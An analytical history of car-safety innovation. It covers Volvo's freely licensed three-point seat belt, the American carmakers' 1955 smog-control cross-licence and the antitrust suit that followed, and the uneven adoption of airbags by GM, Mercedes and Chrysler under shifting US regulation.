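Popular summaries often get the study wrong. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* says that all 37,511 people wore three-point belts and that none of them died. Lemelson-MIT's profile says Bohlin reported that thousands of lives had already been saved, which a sample with 51 deaths could not have shown.

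Even so, the study seems to have influenced governments. Bohlin believed it was decisive when American officials debated whether to keep the shoulder belt in their 1968 standard, and again when Australia considered requiring people to wear belts. According to Volvo's 1999 text, the study helped William Haddon, by then at the federal safety bureau, to argue for three-point belts. Both accounts come from Volvo, and Bohlin qualified his with "as far as I understand".

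### How many lives the belt has saved

NHTSA estimates that three-point belts reduce the risk of death in a crash by at least 45 percent, according to Lemelson-MIT. Kahane's example of head-on crashes implies a reduction of about 42 percent for drivers who already had energy-absorbing steering columns.

Volvo Cars' background paper cites estimates that seat belts saved about 15,200 lives in the United States in 2004 and about 11,700 drivers in the European Union in 2005. It also reports that about 565 people a year died in cars in Britain without wearing a belt, and that the transport department thought more than 300 of those who died in 2007 might have lived if they had worn one.

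The best-known figure, a million lives saved worldwide, comes from Volvo. Volvo's *Acclaim and Awards for Bohlin's Belt* (1999) put the total at "several hundred thousand". A dealer's page, University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, says Volvo's estimate had passed one million by the time Bohlin died in September 2002. Yet Volvo Cars wrote of "many hundreds of thousands" in January 2009 and "well over one million" in its anniversary release seven months later. A footnote to that release says Volvo made the estimate itself from general and in-house statistics, but does not show the calculation. Priceonomics has since attributed the figure to Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, which makes it look more independent.

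The estimate that three-point belts have saved a million lives is plausible. The American and European estimates alone come to about 27,000 lives a year, though fewer people wore belts in earlier decades. But the total includes lives saved by every manufacturer's three-point belts. Carmakers would have fitted many of those belts even if Volvo had charged for its patent, so the figure does not measure what opening the patent achieved.

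### What the free patent changed

Volvo now says the belt spread fast because other carmakers could use the design for free. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* says it was "very soon" in virtually every car in the world. Bohlin's 1981 history contradicts this even for Sweden.

Swedes adopted seat belts early. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA), says that more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts by 1961. A year later, the Swedish road authority estimated that over 60 percent of cars on the road had some kind of belt in front. But most of these were diagonal, and Bohlin wrote that three-point belts were "almost entirely" confined to Volvos.

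Other belt makers had seen his design and preferred their own. Klippan, a Swedish supplier whose belts Saab used, sold diagonal belts and then moved to a Y-shaped belt, for which it had sought a patent in 1957. It adopted Volvo's approach only in 1964. According to Bohlin, several manufacturers ignored the low, fixed buckle because other layouts were easier to install and market. Companies also kept patenting alternatives. Later American patents citing Bohlin's include one granted to Klippan's predecessor in 1965 and one to Ford in 1966.

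Klippan changed its belts in 1964. If Volvo offered the patent to everyone in 1959, Klippan ignored the offer for five years. If Volvo made the offer in 1963, as Lemelson-MIT suggests, the free licence may have contributed to the change a year later. Without a dated document, there is no way to tell which year is right.

Regulation did more than the open patent to remove alternative belt designs. In July 1966 Sweden issued rules that excluded diagonal belts in seats beside a door and, in practice, Y-shaped belts. Sweden then required three-point belts in the front of new cars from the 1969 model year, ten years after Volvo made them standard. Bohlin acknowledged in 1977 that other carmakers had adopted Volvo's features "partly due to regulations".

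| | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| New cars must have belts | 1969 models, front seats | January 1974 |
| People must wear them | January 1975, front seats | 1976, with fines from August 1984 |
| Share of people wearing them | About 80% in 1979 | About 60% before the fines, over 90% after |

According to the German patent office, change came much more slowly in Germany, which required belts in new cars five years after Sweden did. Many Germans resisted wearing them until the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. Volvo's patent would have been free to use in Germany too, so it cannot explain why Sweden required belts first.

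Sweden had other advantages. The State Power Board had started research early, and the government began testing and approving belts in 1958. Newspapers, television and motoring organisations promoted them. Volvo hired a racing driver, Orvar Aspholm, who rolled cars at up to 49 mph in front of crowds and climbed out unhurt. Bohlin thought that by making the three-point belt standard, Volvo had also pushed its competitors and encouraged other drivers to buy belts for the cars they already had. If he was right, Volvo's example did more to spread belts in those first years than its open patent did.

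Although Volvos had seat belts, only 25 to 30 percent of people in the front seats wore them in the mid-1960s. Use rose to about 40 percent by 1972, then much faster as Volvo added self-retracting belts and a reminder light. Sweden's 1975 seat belt law raised it to about 95 percent.

### What Volvo gave up and what it gained

A royalty would probably not have made much difference to rivals in the early 1960s. Ronan put Ford's cost for a simple lap belt at about $5 in 1956. Even if a three-point belt cost twice as much, a 5 percent royalty would have added 50 cents. Doubt about whether customers wanted belts at all gave some carmakers a better reason to leave them out. Volvo probably gave up little income at first, because hardly anyone else was using the design.

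The patent became more valuable once governments required belts. American patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so Bohlin's would have run until July 1979. The United States required shoulder belts from 1968 and, from 1974, a shoulder strap that stayed attached to the lap belt. By then, a small royalty on millions of cars a year could have earned Volvo a substantial sum, unless rivals had found a way around the patent's claims.

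A paid licence might also have made regulation harder. Bohlin said Sweden's 1966 rules largely adopted Volvo's ideas. Other carmakers would have had good reason to oppose rules that made them pay a competitor, and officials might have accepted weaker belts to avoid the dispute. This is guesswork, since no such dispute took place, but it is a better argument that the free patent mattered than the claim that rivals rushed to copy the belt.

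Volvo gained from opening the patent. Its rivals had to redesign their belts to meet rules that Volvo's already satisfied, and it could present itself as a company that put lives before royalties. Priceonomics argues that sharing the design suited Volvo's brand and that keeping it exclusive would have hurt the brand. But the gift can't have added much to Volvo's reputation for safety while the company seldom mentioned it, and how much that reputation was worth in sales is a separate question. American carmakers also shared their smog-control patents without payment in the same years.

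Since 2019, sixty years after the belt appeared, Volvo has also let anyone download its safety research through its Equal Vehicles for All project, described in Volvo Cars' *E.V.A. Initiative*. The research draws on real accidents since the 1970s involving more than 50,000 cars and 80,000 occupants, and covers how injuries differ between women, men and children.

Volvo's 2019 release of its accident research is better documented than its 1959 release of the belt patent, and it helps rivals differently. Rivals could see how Bohlin's belt worked by looking inside a Volvo, and needed only permission to copy it. The accident data took Volvo decades to collect, and no competitor could get it by taking a car apart. However, a company that downloads the research must still design its own belts and seats. In that respect, the 2019 release is more like Bohlin's study of 28,000 accidents, which Volvo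 also published for its competitors to read.

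## The carmakers' royalty-free agreement on smog controls, 1955 to 1969

In 1955, four years before Volvo introduced its belt, the large American carmakers agreed to let one another use their smog-control patents without payment. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued them, alleging that the agreement was part of a conspiracy to avoid competing over smog controls and to delay installing them. The companies denied it and settled before trial.

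Smog had become a serious problem in Los Angeles. According to Volti, the car industry vehemently denied that exhaust was a major cause until the early 1950s, when Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology proved that it was. Smog controls were even harder to sell than seat belts, because a driver who paid for a cleaner car still breathed everyone else's exhaust.

### What the carmakers agreed to share

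General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors signed the agreement, a cross-licence dated 1 July 1955, and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, ran it. It covered patents the companies already had and those they obtained later. The companies also promised to exchange all their technical data on the licensed devices.

The carmakers explained their reasons for the agreement in General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which all the defendants filed together in a later case. They said California officials had pressed them to reduce emissions before any law required it, and engineers first needed agreed ways to measure exhaust. They also argued that there was no market demand for smog controls, which raised a car's price and affected its engine.

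Some of the cooperation was technical. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists reports by Toyota on catalytic converters, by Ford on ceramic exhaust manifolds and by Nissan on correcting measurements for humidity. The inclusion of Toyota and Nissan supports the companies' description of the agreement as "open-access". But most of the reports date from 1967 to 1969, when federal emission standards were already being introduced, so they are poor evidence of what the companies shared in the first ten years.

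Other terms had less to do with research. No company could publish its development work or announce a finished device unless the others agreed, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). Manuel Real, the federal judge who handled the later lawsuits, based that ruling on the companies' documents.

### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department filed its complaint on 10 January 1969, after a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California summarised the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing smog controls, and in buying patents on them from others.

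The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint*, which Washington and 14 other states filed in 1970, gives a more detailed version of the allegations. The carmakers complained that the later suits copied the federal one almost word for word. The states alleged that the companies had agreed to install smog controls only on a common date and to limit publicity about their research. They also alleged that the companies had agreed to assess outside inventors' patents together, and that none would take a licence unless the others could have one on equally good terms. That would have stopped an inventor from making the carmakers compete for a patent.

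Two of the alleged delays concerned the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft. Some unburned fuel leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, and in older cars it escaped into the air. Positive crankcase ventilation sends it back into the engine to burn. According to the State of Washington and the other states, the companies agreed in 1961 to keep this device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it nationally a year earlier and at least some were willing to. In late 1962 and 1963, the states alleged, the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California was preparing to require.

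The carmakers replied that they had installed the devices voluntarily. They had fitted them to 1961 models sold in California and 1963 models nationwide, both before the law required it. Ate Up With Motor's *A Summary of Early U.S. Emissions Standards* confirms that most of the industry moved early and calls this unusual. But the reply doesn't answer the charge, because an industry can fit a device before a mandate and still do so later than some of its members would have alone.

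The equipment was not necessarily expensive, either. In a 1964 staff report kept with the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index*, state engineers estimated that adding Volkswagen's crankcase system to a used car would cost a motorist $7 to $9. Volkswagen, which was not a defendant, already had the system in more than 3 million cars. It was a simple design for a small engine, so an American V-8 may have needed a more expensive one.

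### Outside inventors in California

Companies that made no cars took up the harder problem of exhaust controls. In 1961 four partnerships applied for California's approval of their devices. One paired the chemical company W. R. Grace with Norris-Thermador, and another paired American Machine and Foundry with Chromalloy. Time's *Autos* put their combined spending at about $20 million. Three of the devices passed the exhaust through a catalyst, and the fourth burned off the remaining fuel with a flame.

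California's law would require exhaust controls only after the state's pollution board had approved at least two devices. The board approved four on 17 June 1964, and Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that new cars sold in the state would need one from 1966.

Eight weeks later, on 12 August, the four carmakers told the board they would meet the requirement on most of their 1966 models. They used their own systems. The dates come from the board's decisions, which the carmakers collected for the Supreme Court in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

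| Exhaust system from | Applied | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Four outside partnerships | February to September 1961 | June 1964 |
| Chrysler | July 1963 | November 1964 |
| Ford | September 1964 | July 1965 |
| General Motors | October 1964 | July 1965 |
| American Motors | October 1964 | July 1965 |

Ford, General Motors and American Motors applied only after the outsiders had won approval. Their systems were nearly identical. Each had an engine-driven pump that blew air into the exhaust ports, and changes to the carburettor and distributor. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had acted only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

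The timing fits that account. Ford could hardly have designed its system from scratch between June and September, so it had probably been working on it for some time. But Ford could have applied before its system was finished, and approval took until the following July, so the dates don't prove that anyone was holding back a device ready for production. Chrysler doesn't fit the pattern, because it applied almost a year before the outsiders won approval, with a cheaper approach that relied on adjusting the engine.

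The outsiders lost their market after the board restricted all four of their approvals in September 1965. The board did this because the state legislature had decided not to require owners to have their smog controls serviced, and it doubted that the outside systems would still meet the standard after a year without servicing. It also limited Chrysler's approval to 1966 models. The limit did not apply to the other carmakers, because the board had approved their systems on 14 July, one day after the cut-off date.

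The one outside device approved for used cars cost about $85 to $90, a Los Angeles pollution official recalled, which was above the state's price limit of $65. He also told legislators that Norris-Thermador wanted some assurance about future laws before it invested millions in production.

These were reasonable grounds for the board's decision, and none depended on a conspiracy. But anyone thinking of inventing another smog control could see that four partnerships had spent years meeting the state's standard, and that the carmakers, the only large customers, had then chosen their own equipment.

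### The settlement

After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. The court entered it on 29 October 1969. According to its text, reprinted in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), the court had made no finding on the facts or the law and the companies had admitted nothing.

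Several states and cities had tried to block the settlement. They wanted a trial because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim triple damages in their own suits. The judge refused to block it and said the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory".

A lawyer for General Motors said the companies had settled so that their engineers could "get on with the job". In their joint brief, General Motors and the other defendants added that once the suit was filed, any engineer who kept cooperating risked prosecution. This may have been true, but a company with something to hide would also have wanted to avoid a trial. Chrysler told Time that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. Fear of similar charges could discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety.

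The decree gave the carmakers 120 days to leave the 1955 agreement. It banned them from agreeing to delay installing smog controls, restrict publicity or assess outsiders' patents together. They could no longer pool future patents or exchange confidential information about devices in development. They could still share basic research and test methods, and license particular patents they already held.

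The decree also barred the carmakers from jointly telling regulators whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the agency had authorised a joint statement in writing. When companies answer separately, an official may learn that one of them can meet a standard that another calls impossible.

The government objected to the promises that came with the patent sharing, not to the sharing itself. The decree required the carmakers to license the patents already in the pool, without royalties, to anyone who asked.

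In 1982 the court relaxed the decree. It allowed joint research and dropped the limits on exchanging information and making joint statements, but for another five years it kept the ban on agreements to delay installation.

No court ever decided whether the carmakers had delayed smog controls. By 1973 the states and cities had given up trying to prove a specific delay in development, or a conspiracy to keep outside manufacturers out of the business. They still wanted the carmakers to fit smog controls to older cars at the carmakers' expense. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay installation, but he ruled that antitrust law protects competition and could not be used to clean the air, and he dismissed 34 suits. He also found that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself, though he called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular".

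### How free patents can slow a technology down

An inventor normally profits from a patent by keeping rivals from using the invention or by charging them for it. Members of the 1955 agreement could do neither to one another. American factories built about 8.6 million cars in 1966, so once every car needed a smog control, an outsider with an essential patent could have earned $8.6 million a year by charging $1 a car. A carmaker with the same patent would have collected nothing from the other members, who would also have had its technical data.

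Royalty-free sharing weakens the incentive to invent but doesn't remove it. A carmaker that expects a mandate still saves money by finding a cheaper way to comply, which may be why Chrysler kept working on its engine adjustments. Sharing can also spare companies the cost of each solving the same problem. The record does not show which effect was larger.

An agreement on installation dates does more obvious harm. The carmakers probably wanted one because they were worried about regulators. If buyers did not care about smog controls, no company could have gained customers by fitting them early. But the first company to fit a device would have shown that it worked, and California could then have required it on every car, at a permanent cost to that company as well as its rivals. The same mandate would have created a market for the outside inventors, who had no cars to sell.

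The length of any delay is uncertain. The 15 states alleged that the crankcase device reached the rest of the country one model year late. The plaintiffs in the later suits claimed a delay of three years for that device and seven for the improved version.

It is also hard to tell how much ending the agreement changed, because a new law came within about a year of it. In 1970 Congress ordered 90 percent cuts in the main pollutants by the middle of the decade, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported in 1971 that the companies' research had increased significantly since then. By 1973 the plaintiffs' own lawyers conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy".

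Volvo's free patent carried none of these risks, because Volvo gave away a design that was already in its cars. It did not receive rights to its rivals' future inventions or promise to wait for those companies. Other companies were slow to adopt the three-point belt, but Volvo's cars had it anyway. If Volvo had agreed with them on a common date for introducing the belt, its customers might have had to wait until the slowest company was ready.

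## Airbags at General Motors, Mercedes and Chrysler, 1973 to 1990

In June 1970, eight months after it settled the smog-control case, General Motors told the US government that it would put airbags in all its cars by the 1975 model year. It sold 10,243 cars with airbags and stopped offering them after the 1976 models. Mercedes-Benz began selling a different kind of airbag in 1981, and Chrysler made driver airbags standard between 1988 and 1990.

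For most of this period, American officials were proposing, postponing, cancelling or phasing in Standard 208, the rule that required passive restraints. Until 1997, carmakers could satisfy it with automatic belts, which wrap around people as they close the door, instead of airbags. But the rule affected nearly every company's plans, so it is hard to say how voluntary the early airbags were.

### How an airbag works

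An airbag is a folded fabric cushion that fills with gas during a crash. When sensors detect the car slowing far more sharply than brakes could manage, a control unit sets off the inflator. The full bag lets gas out as the person presses into it. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Protective airbags*, a company history, this basic principle has changed little since 1981.

An airbag has very little time to fill. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 mph and slows steadily to a stop in 100 milliseconds, a tenth of a second. An unbelted driver keeps moving forward, and gets 5 inches closer to the steering wheel in about 44 milliseconds and a foot closer in about 67. If the bag takes 30 milliseconds to fill and must be full before the driver has moved 5 inches, the sensors have about 14 milliseconds to detect a serious crash. A small car has less front end to crush and stops sooner, so its sensors have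 even less time. The bag is still bursting open when it hits a child leaning on the dashboard.

GM designed its airbag, which it called an air cushion, to make belts unnecessary. Edward Cole, GM's president, disliked seat belts and thought a cushion would free people from fastening them. Albaum reports that the first 1,000 cars GM built with air cushions, in 1973, had no belts. The insurer Allstate added belts to the ones it bought. GM put lap belts in its later airbag cars, so the cushion replaced only the shoulder belt. A padded panel stopped the knees so that an unbelted person wouldn't slide under the bag.

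Mercedes treated the three-point belt as the main protection and the airbag as a supplement. Clark (2011), in *Mercedes-Benz Safety*, a history on an enthusiasts' website, writes that the company paired the airbag with a belt tensioner, which uses a small explosive charge to pull the belt tight within milliseconds. At first the driver got the airbag and the front passenger got the tensioner. Mercedes inflated its airbag by burning a solid propellant that gave off nitrogen, while the early American test cars used compressed gas.

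An airbag that replaces the shoulder belt must be large and open with great force because it has to stop an adult's upper body by itself, while one that works with a belt can open with less force.

### General Motors' shrinking plans

GM's offer to put airbags in every car was partly a request for more time. In May 1970, NHTSA proposed requiring passive restraints from January 1973. GM replied with its own timetable: 150,000 airbag systems in the 1973 model year, capacity for a million in the next, and airbags as standard equipment in all cars and light trucks from the 1975 models. Six weeks earlier, Cole had said that GM could not tell when its airbags would be ready for volume production. Albaum notes that GM never explained the change.

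Other carmakers fought the rule, which NHTSA issued in November 1970 with a deadline of July 1973 for front seats. On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, met President Nixon, and Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman testified many years later that Nixon had told him to order the transportation secretary to stop the airbag regulations. A White House memorandum from August 1971 supports his account. That October the government proposed to postpone the requirement until August 1975. In the meantime, carmakers could fit an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

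In December 1972, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge from Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and several foreign companies. The court agreed that NHTSA could require technology that carmakers had not yet fully developed. But it found, by two votes to one, that the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for tests to be repeatable, and it ordered NHTSA to revise the standard.

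GM had not joined the lawsuit, but the ruling gave it a reason to wait. It was then planning to build 100,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and a million for 1975. In June 1973 Cole put both plans on hold because NHTSA had no final standard that GM could use to certify its cars. NHTSA resolved this in August by adopting a test dummy that GM had helped develop. Cole then announced that GM had cut its plans to 50,000 airbag cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. He said the rule had come too late for GM to prepare for mass production.

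*Passive Restraint Systems*, part of a 1982 paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that carmakers offered airbags or automatic belts each time the government proposed a rule, then reduced their plans when officials or judges changed or delayed it. Within six months after GM cut its plans to 150,000 cars, a company spokesman said even that number was probably too high.

The timing fits GM's retreat well, but GM also had a new reason to doubt the airbag itself. In June 1973 it presented a study in which four of its engineers examined 706 fatal crashes and judged what might have saved each victim. They estimated that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent if everyone had worn them. An actuary at Allstate objected that both sets of accident files were biased, and that half the files came from a GM insurance subsidiary whose fatal cases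 included too many severe single-car crashes. Still, the study gave GM's managers an argument for moving slowly. Cole, the airbag's strongest supporter at GM, retired in September 1974.

### Why so few buyers chose GM's airbag

GM sold airbags on Cadillacs and on some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It charged roughly $200 to $300, depending on the year, and told NHTSA in 1975 that it lost $250 on each system. It had already spent $60 million on the programme, nearly $6,000 for every airbag car it would eventually sell. Losing money on each sale would have given GM little reason to seek more sales, unless it expected higher production to bring down the cost.

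GM's explanation was that buyers weren't interested. In 1975 it surveyed 475 people who had bought full-size Oldsmobiles. Sixty-eight percent were at least somewhat aware of the airbag, 11 percent had considered it, and 3 percent, or about 14 people, had bought it. A third said they would have a great deal of interest at $100, but only 1 percent did at $300. Since 1973, Allstate had offered a 30 percent discount on part of its premium for cars with airbags, so the option could also save buyers a little money.

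The oil embargo of October 1973 caused sales of large cars to collapse just as GM put airbags in them. This helps explain why GM sold 10,243 airbag cars when it could have built 100,000 a year, but not why 97 percent of the people who still bought a large Oldsmobile left the airbag off.

Other surveys gave very different results, depending on how the researchers presented the choice. In 1972 Chrysler gave respondents a statement that listed many drawbacks of airbags and few of belts. After reading it, 84 percent preferred seat belts and 3 percent preferred airbags. In a 1971 GM study near Chicago, which GM did not make public at the time, about half the people preferred airbags, even after hearing GM's price estimates. In 1979 GM asked a group of large-car owners to choose between a $360 airbag and automatic belts that cost $80 to $150, and 70 percent chose the airbag. They could not choose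 to keep ordinary belts and save the money.

There is also good evidence that GM did little to sell the airbag. In 1976 Albert Karr, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described meeting resistance when he tried to buy a car with one. The *Journal* found that many dealers knew little about the device and often discouraged customers who asked. Karr asked Cole, by then retired, whether GM had created a desire for the airbag, and Cole said no. Three years later E. M. Estes, who succeeded Cole as president, admitted on television that GM "didn't really push" it.

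NHTSA later paid for a study of what had gone wrong. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983) drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. As Albaum summarises it, the study found no evidence that GM lacked commitment. It blamed dealers' lack of commitment and consumers' fears, which GM had failed to discover because its limited research had mostly compared airbags with automatic belts. The study concluded that a company selling airbags would first have to calm the fears that let people dismiss the product as poor value.

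The study clears GM too easily. Estes's admission contradicts it, and if GM had been determined to sell airbags, it would have trained its dealers and found out what worried its customers. But the study is right that people who tell an interviewer they like airbags may not pay for one. Demand was probably weak at $300, and GM made little effort to strengthen it. The court ruling helps explain why GM cut its production plans, but not why it found no buyers for most of the cars it was still ready to build.

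### Mercedes-Benz and the supplemental airbag

Mercedes began airbag research in 1966 and practical trials a year later. Clark says American plans to require automatic protection spurred the work further. On 23 October 1971 the company applied for a German patent that described the system it would sell ten years later. In that system, sensors register a sharp deceleration and ignite a propellant that fills the bag.

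In 1969 Mercedes told American officials that it could not meet their first proposed deadline. By 1975 it was telling them that a strong passenger compartment and a three-point belt were the main protection in a crash, and that an airbag could only add to these. In May 1980, with the rule due to take effect for the largest 1982 models, Mercedes told NHTSA that it planned to put airbags in every 1982 car it sold in the United States.

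Mercedes showed its airbag system at the Geneva Motor Show in 1981 and put it on sale in the S-Class, its largest car, that July. The driver's airbag and the passenger's belt tensioner together cost DM 1,525.50, about 2.5 percent of the price of a 500 SEL. Clark reports that 2,636 buyers chose the option in the first year and calls this the start of a "resounding success".

The share of S-Class buyers who ordered an airbag in the first year can only be estimated without that year's sales figures. Mercedes built close to 900,000 saloons and coupés of that generation over about twelve years, so the 2,636 orders probably came from 3 or 4 percent of buyers, about the same share as among GM's Oldsmobile customers. Mercedes responded to the low demand differently from GM, making the airbag available on all its cars in 1982 and standard on all of them by 1992. It could be patient because its customers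 were already paying a great deal for their cars and it had not promised to put airbags in millions of cars.

Histories of the Mercedes airbag exaggerate in two ways. Clark calls Mercedes the first manufacturer to present the airbag and belt tensioner in a series-production car, which is true only of the two together, since GM had sold airbags seven years earlier. He also says the United States kept postponing its rule because American airbags had injured and killed people, but the delays Albaum describes came mainly from carmakers' lobbying, the dispute over the crash-test dummy and officials' fear of public opposition. By April 1976, GM's and Ford's airbags had inflated in 89 crashes, and four people had died. One was an unrestrained infant hurt in hard braking, and two others were in cars whose passenger compartments had been destroyed.

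Germany did not require airbags in 1981, so Mercedes sold the S-Class system there voluntarily. But the American rule had helped start the research, and it influenced when Mercedes brought airbags to the United States. When NHTSA proposed a delay early in 1981, Mercedes said the proposal had caught it in the middle of its preparations, and it reconsidered. Late that year Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, cancelled the rule and then travelled to Germany to ask the company to sell airbags in America anyway. Mercedes announced in January 1983 that it would.

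Mercedes called the airbag a "supplemental restraint system", and other manufacturers copied the phrase. Albaum suggests that the name may have offered some defence against product liability suits, since "supplemental" implied that drivers still needed to wear a belt.

Volvo, which had led on belts, was slower to adopt airbags. It supplied 75 small cars with airbags for a test by Allstate in the mid-1970s and planned airbags for 4,000 of its 1982 models. But it preferred a law requiring people to wear belts, and it did not put an airbag on general sale until the late 1980s.

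### Ford's Tempo and the return of the rule

Peck cancelled the passive restraint rule in October 1981 because carmakers planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach. He argued that people who disliked belts would detach them, so the rule would add about $1 billion a year to the price of cars for little benefit. He still thought airbags worked, and he tried to persuade carmakers to offer them voluntarily.

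GM and Chrysler did not respond positively. Ford's safety director, Roger Maugh, saw a chance to use a mothballed pilot plant that the company was still paying for. He and Peck worked out a plan for the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, to order 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. Ford announced in April 1984 that it would supply Tempos in the 1985 model year at about $7,000 each. It hoped orders from private fleets would bring the total to 35,000. Albaum says Ralph Nader helped find buyers.

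No rule obliged Ford to build these cars, but they were a poor test of whether ordinary motorists would pay for an airbag, because the government had helped to design the order and paid for the cars. The Tempo mattered more as engineering. Nearly all earlier experience with airbags on American roads had come from large cars, and carmakers had argued for years that small cars were much harder to equip.

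Insurance companies had sued to restore the rule. In June 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that NHTSA had cancelled it without adequate reasons. The court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". It said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a new version of Standard 208 in July 1984. It required passive restraints in 10 percent of each company's cars in the 1987 model year, 25 percent in 1988, 40 percent in 1989 and all of them from 1990. The rule would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed strict enough seat belt laws by April 1989, but they didn't.

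Dole's rule still allowed automatic belts but encouraged airbags. During the phase-in, a car with an airbag could count as one and a half cars towards the quota. NHTSA later let carmakers that fitted a driver's airbag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger's side until 1993, so they could postpone the harder problem of designing a passenger airbag.

### Chrysler's change of mind

Chrysler had been among the airbag's firmest opponents. In 1971 it told NHTSA that it could not meet the passive restraint rule by the deadline and did not know when it could. Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags that same year, moved from Ford to Chrysler in 1978. Yet in 1988 Chrysler began making driver airbags standard on some models, and by the 1990 model year it had them in all the passenger cars it built in the United States.

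The new rule reduced the extra cost of choosing an airbag. In 1971 the alternative was an ordinary belt, so Iacocca could count the airbag's whole price as an extra cost. In 1988 Chrysler would soon need some kind of passive restraint in every car. *Passive Restraint Systems* put the likely price of automatic belts at roughly $60 to $115 and of airbags at $250 to $425, in 1981 dollars. For a carmaker that had to buy one or the other, the airbag's extra cost was only the difference between them, and a driver's-side airbag alone cost less than a full set.

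Automatic belts were also a poor selling point. They had worked well in the Volkswagen Rabbit, where 84 percent of owners told researchers they would want an automatic system in their next car. Only 41 percent of owners of GM's small Chevette said the same, and they complained more than Rabbit owners of discomfort and inconvenience. An airbag stayed out of sight until a crash, and Chrysler could present it as a reason to buy the car.

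Chrysler's adoption was therefore only partly voluntary. The law required it to fit some kind of automatic restraint, and Chrysler chose the more expensive kind, the airbag, and made it standard instead of optional. There is no sign that it would have made the same choice in 1988 if Peck's cancellation of the rule had stood.

### Whether buyers or the rule brought airbags

*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) concludes that carmakers offered airbags mainly because buyers would pay for them. Buyers became more willing to pay as they heard from the media and friends how airbags performed in real crashes. The two economists think the market generally worked efficiently, and they doubt that safety regulation added much.

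Albaum wrote his history with the support of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group that campaigned for airbags. He had sat on its board for eighteen years, and he does not claim to be neutral. But he agrees with Mannering and Winston that the rule did not require airbags until buyers had already chosen them over automatic belts because they believed airbags were safer. He adds that airbags spread in Canada, Australia and much of Europe through customer demand, after good experience in the United States.

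The two accounts differ over where that experience came from. Buyers could learn from real crashes only if enough cars had airbags, but by 1981 only about 10,000 to 12,000 cars with airbags had ever been on American roads. Two major suppliers, Eaton and Allied Chemical, had left the business, and Albaum writes that the rest of the airbag industry was disappearing for lack of contracts.

The cost of an airbag also depended on how many were made. In 1980 GM estimated that an airbag would cost the customer $1,100 if GM made 100,000 a year, and $650 to $700 if it made 400,000. At $1,100 very few people would have ordered one, so production would have stayed small and the price high. A rule could prevent this by making carmakers buy passive restraints in large numbers. GM had an interest in high estimates while it was fighting the rule, but independent analysts also expected mass production to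 bring large savings.

| | The passive restraint rule | Plans for airbags |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | NHTSA requires passive restraints from July 1973 | GM plans them for all cars by the 1975 models |
| 1971–1973 | Government postpones the rule; a court orders new tests | GM cuts its 1974 and 1975 plans to 150,000 cars |
| December 1976 to January 1977 | Transportation secretary declines to impose a rule | GM and Ford agree to sell airbags in a large trial |
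| June 1977 | A new secretary requires passive restraints from the 1982 models | The trial collapses; GM, Ford and Chrysler later plan airbags as options |
| 1980–1981 | NHTSA delays the rule, then cancels it | GM and Ford drop their plans |
| 1983–1984 | Supreme Court rejects the cancellation; Dole issues a new rule | Mercedes announces US sales; Ford agrees to supply Tempos |
| 1987–1990 | The new rule phases in | Chrysler makes driver airbags standard |

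*Passive Restraint Systems* finds that carmakers' offers rose and fell with the threat of a rule. The table broadly supports this, but two episodes do not fit. In January 1977 GM agreed to prepare for as many as 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford agreed to build 140,000, because the government had decided against a mandate. Both agreements let the companies withdraw if officials proposed a new rule, and the trial ended when officials did so two months later. In June 1980 GM cancelled its airbags for the 1982 models while the rule was still in force, because the company could comply with automatic belts and wanted to save about $20 million in a year of heavy losses.

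A rule on passive restraints was therefore not enough to get airbags into cars. Buyers also had to prefer them to the cheaper alternative, as Mannering and Winston argue. But nobody knows whether carmakers would have offered buyers that choice without the rule. Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA in 1970, had refused to let companies test airbags as options because he feared a repeat of Ford's experience in 1956. GM's weak airbag sales later seemed to prove him right, though the company had hardly tried to sell them.

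Mercedes is the best evidence that airbags could have spread without a mandate. It began selling them in Germany when no rule required them, and continued after a slow first year. But it took eleven years for airbags to become standard across the range of this one expensive brand. Without a mandate, American buyers of ordinary cars would probably have got airbags eventually, but much later than they did.

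### Lives saved and lives lost

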